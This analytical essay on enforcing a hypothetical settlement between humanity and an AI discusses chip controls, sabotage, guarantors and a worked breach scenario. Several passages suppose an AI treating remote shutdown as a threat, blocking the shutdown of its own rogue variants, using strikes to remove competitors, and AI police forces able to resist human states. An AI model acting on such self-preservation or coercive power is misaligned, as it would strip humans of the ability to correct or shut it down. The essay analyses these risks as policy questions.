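Chip controls also concentrate power. Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse a system for tracking chips and researchers. They reply that the present race is more dangerous, because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. This is a good argument for preventing superintelligence, but a weaker one for a settlement with an AI that already exists, because whoever controlled the chips would also decide whether that AI could run.

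The draft treaty would allow its council to switch off chips remotely if it couldn't verify their use. An AI might regard that power as a threat. The parties could require both sides to consent to each shutdown, but then the AI could block humans from shutting down one of its own rogue variants, and humans could refuse consent to protect a rogue laboratory.

### Sabotage as a last resort

The draft treaty would let states stop a project by force if monitoring failed. They could sabotage it with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb the data centre, even in a country that had not joined the treaty. The attacker would have to explain its action publicly and stop once the project had ended, and other parties would promise not to retaliate.

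Hendrycks and colleagues think states are already close to deterring each other in this way without a treaty. They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rivals would covertly degrade the training runs of a state seeking dominance and, if necessary, attack its data centres. To make this safer, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states announce in advance how they would escalate, allow some outside scrutiny of their data centres and build them far from cities. They aim to keep the peace among states and don't propose a bargain with an AI.

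In a settlement with an AI, sabotage could stop a defector before it finished training a dangerous rival AI, whereas a trial would come too late. But a nuclear-armed state might treat a strike on its data centre as the start of a war, even if it had promised not to treat it that way. Putting data centres in remote places would reduce deaths from a strike, but it might also make leaders more willing to attack. The threat of sabotage also gives a defector a reason to hide its project or bury it underground.

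The AI would have its own reasons to object to sabotage as a safeguard. Sabotage deters only if data centres remain vulnerable, and the AI would depend on data centres too. A hostile state could destroy the machines the AI received under the settlement and claim to be stopping a forbidden project. An AI that supplied the evidence for a strike could also use the strike to remove a competitor. Sabotage risks war, which makes it far worse than an ordinary breach such as a missed payment.

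### Paying holdouts without rewarding threats

RENAMO joined peacetime politics in Mozambique partly because the United Nations had money to offer it. Under the draft treaty, the main reward for joining would be access to technology, since only members could buy AI chips or operate large clusters. A settlement with an AI could also offer holdouts a share of what the AI produces, such as new medicines. This might win over a country that fears being left behind, but not a total spoiler.

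Payments can also encourage the behaviour they are meant to stop. If a rival AI project costs $10 billion to start and the usual payment for abandoning one is $30 billion, countries that never wanted such a project have a reason to start one. In 1994 the United States promised North Korea fuel oil and two nuclear reactors if it froze its plutonium programme. The deal collapsed, and North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. It had received much of the oil but neither reactor, so people still disagree about whether the payments were too generous or the promises too unreliable.

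A settlement could reduce the danger by making the same offer to every country and paying in instalments that stop after a breach. A country would then gain nothing extra by making a threat first. This requires a coalition that controls enough of the chip supply for exclusion to hurt, and exclusion hurts less as more countries learn to make their own advanced chips. If the AI made the payments, they might be larger and more reliable, but governments could come to depend on the AI and stop enforcing the terms against it.

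### Who could guarantee the deal?

An outside guarantor is one of the safeguards best supported by evidence from civil wars, but a deal between humanity and an AI has no obvious outsider, because every government is on the human side. Rival states could do part of a guarantor's job. In the draft treaty, the United States and China each run their own verification effort, and each would have a motive to expose cheating by the other. This would help against a rogue laboratory or a single cheating state, but not if both powers wanted the AI's resources.

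Other AIs might also guard against spoilers. Scher and Thiergart suggest designing AI systems to follow agreed principles, such as refusing to violate international agreements. They thought this was probably feasible for the systems of 2024 after a few years of research, but might become extremely difficult for more capable ones. If it worked, a laboratory that relied on AI for its research could not easily cheat, because its AIs would refuse to help. The laboratory might get round this by training an AI to be less scrupulous or by using an older open-weight model.

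An AI that judged disputes would be harder to design, because each side could suspect it of bias. The AI in the deal could distrust it because humans would have trained it and might control its hardware, and the humans could distrust it because it might sympathise with another AI. A panel of AI judges would help only if their errors were independent. If each of five judges has a 10 per cent chance of judging a case wrongly and their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. If similar training has given all five the same flaw, the majority will still be wrong 10 per cent of the time.

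A guarantor may also need the power to enforce its decisions. An AI guarantor strong enough to restrain both a major state and another powerful AI would be the strongest actor in the settlement, and no other party could restrain it.

AIs might instead protect themselves. In Goldstein's account of how AIs could gradually form a government, they might pool money to pay for AI police forces that defend ordinary AIs against rogue humans and rogue AIs. These forces might grow until they could resist attacks from small human states, and AIs might then begin to tax one another under threat of force.

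Such a police force would make the AIs less dependent on human promises, and it might stop a rogue laboratory sooner than a reluctant government would. But it would greatly reduce human independence. A force that could raid an illegal laboratory could also stop an elected government from closing a legal one, and the AIs would decide which humans counted as rogue. Small countries would lose their freedom first. The force would also worsen the commitment problem by making the AIs steadily stronger.

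A safer version might let AIs pay for the inspectorate while human courts and police kept the power to arrest people and seize property. Goldstein also suggests giving AIs political and legal rights within existing states, so that they would identify with those states instead of an AI government. AIs would then have less need for a private army, if human police actually protected them. Voting rights would be harder to grant, because the copies of a single AI might soon outnumber human voters.

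### One breach, from detection to repair

Suppose a settlement is in force with all of these safeguards except the AI police. An American laboratory secretly copies the AI and retrains the copy to put the laboratory's interests first. The laboratory uses 1 per cent of its chips for this and logs the work as product testing.

Inspectors rerun a sample of the logged jobs and find one that doesn't match its description. The same week, an engineer reports the project to them. The inspectors inform the AI and the US government at the same time, so neither has to rely on the other's account. The government has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. In the meantime, the AI may stop working for the laboratory, but it must keep its agreements with everyone else.

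On the second day, inspectors enter the data centre with American police and switch off the retrained copy without deleting it. They spend the next three weeks interviewing staff and reading the company's messages. They conclude that executives ordered the project and hid it from the government.

The AI starts from the earlier odds: a 37 per cent chance that the government opposed the breach, 42 per cent that it tolerated it and 21 per cent that it ordered it. Suppose that inspectors would clear the government 80 per cent of the time if it had opposed the breach, 30 per cent if it had tolerated it and 10 per cent if it had ordered it, and would otherwise blame it. The table shows the AI's trust after each finding, and after the government also prosecutes the executives.

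| Inspectors' finding | Trust after the report | Trust after a prosecution too |
|---|---|---|
| Government cleared | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Government blamed | 0.13 | 0.33 |

The AI needs trust above 0.5 to keep the settlement, and in this case the report is enough to preserve it. If the inspectors had found that officials ignored a warning, even a prosecution would not have preserved the settlement.

The laboratory pays the AI the compensation on the published price list and loses a tenth of its chips, which it can recover in stages over two years of clean inspections. The government orders other companies to replace the computing power that the laboratory had been supplying to the AI, so they don't risk an antitrust claim by arranging it among themselves.

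The retrained copy is harder to deal with. If humans delete it, the AI may see the deletion as the kind of act the settlement was supposed to prevent. If they let it run, the company gets what it wanted and the AI gains a rival with much of its own knowledge. The two sides might agree to store it, switched off, until they can decide what to do with it.

This repair depends on the government letting the inspectors in. If the government itself had retrained the copy in a military data centre, it could have refused them entry, and the AI would have had to decide how to respond with little evidence beyond the refusal.
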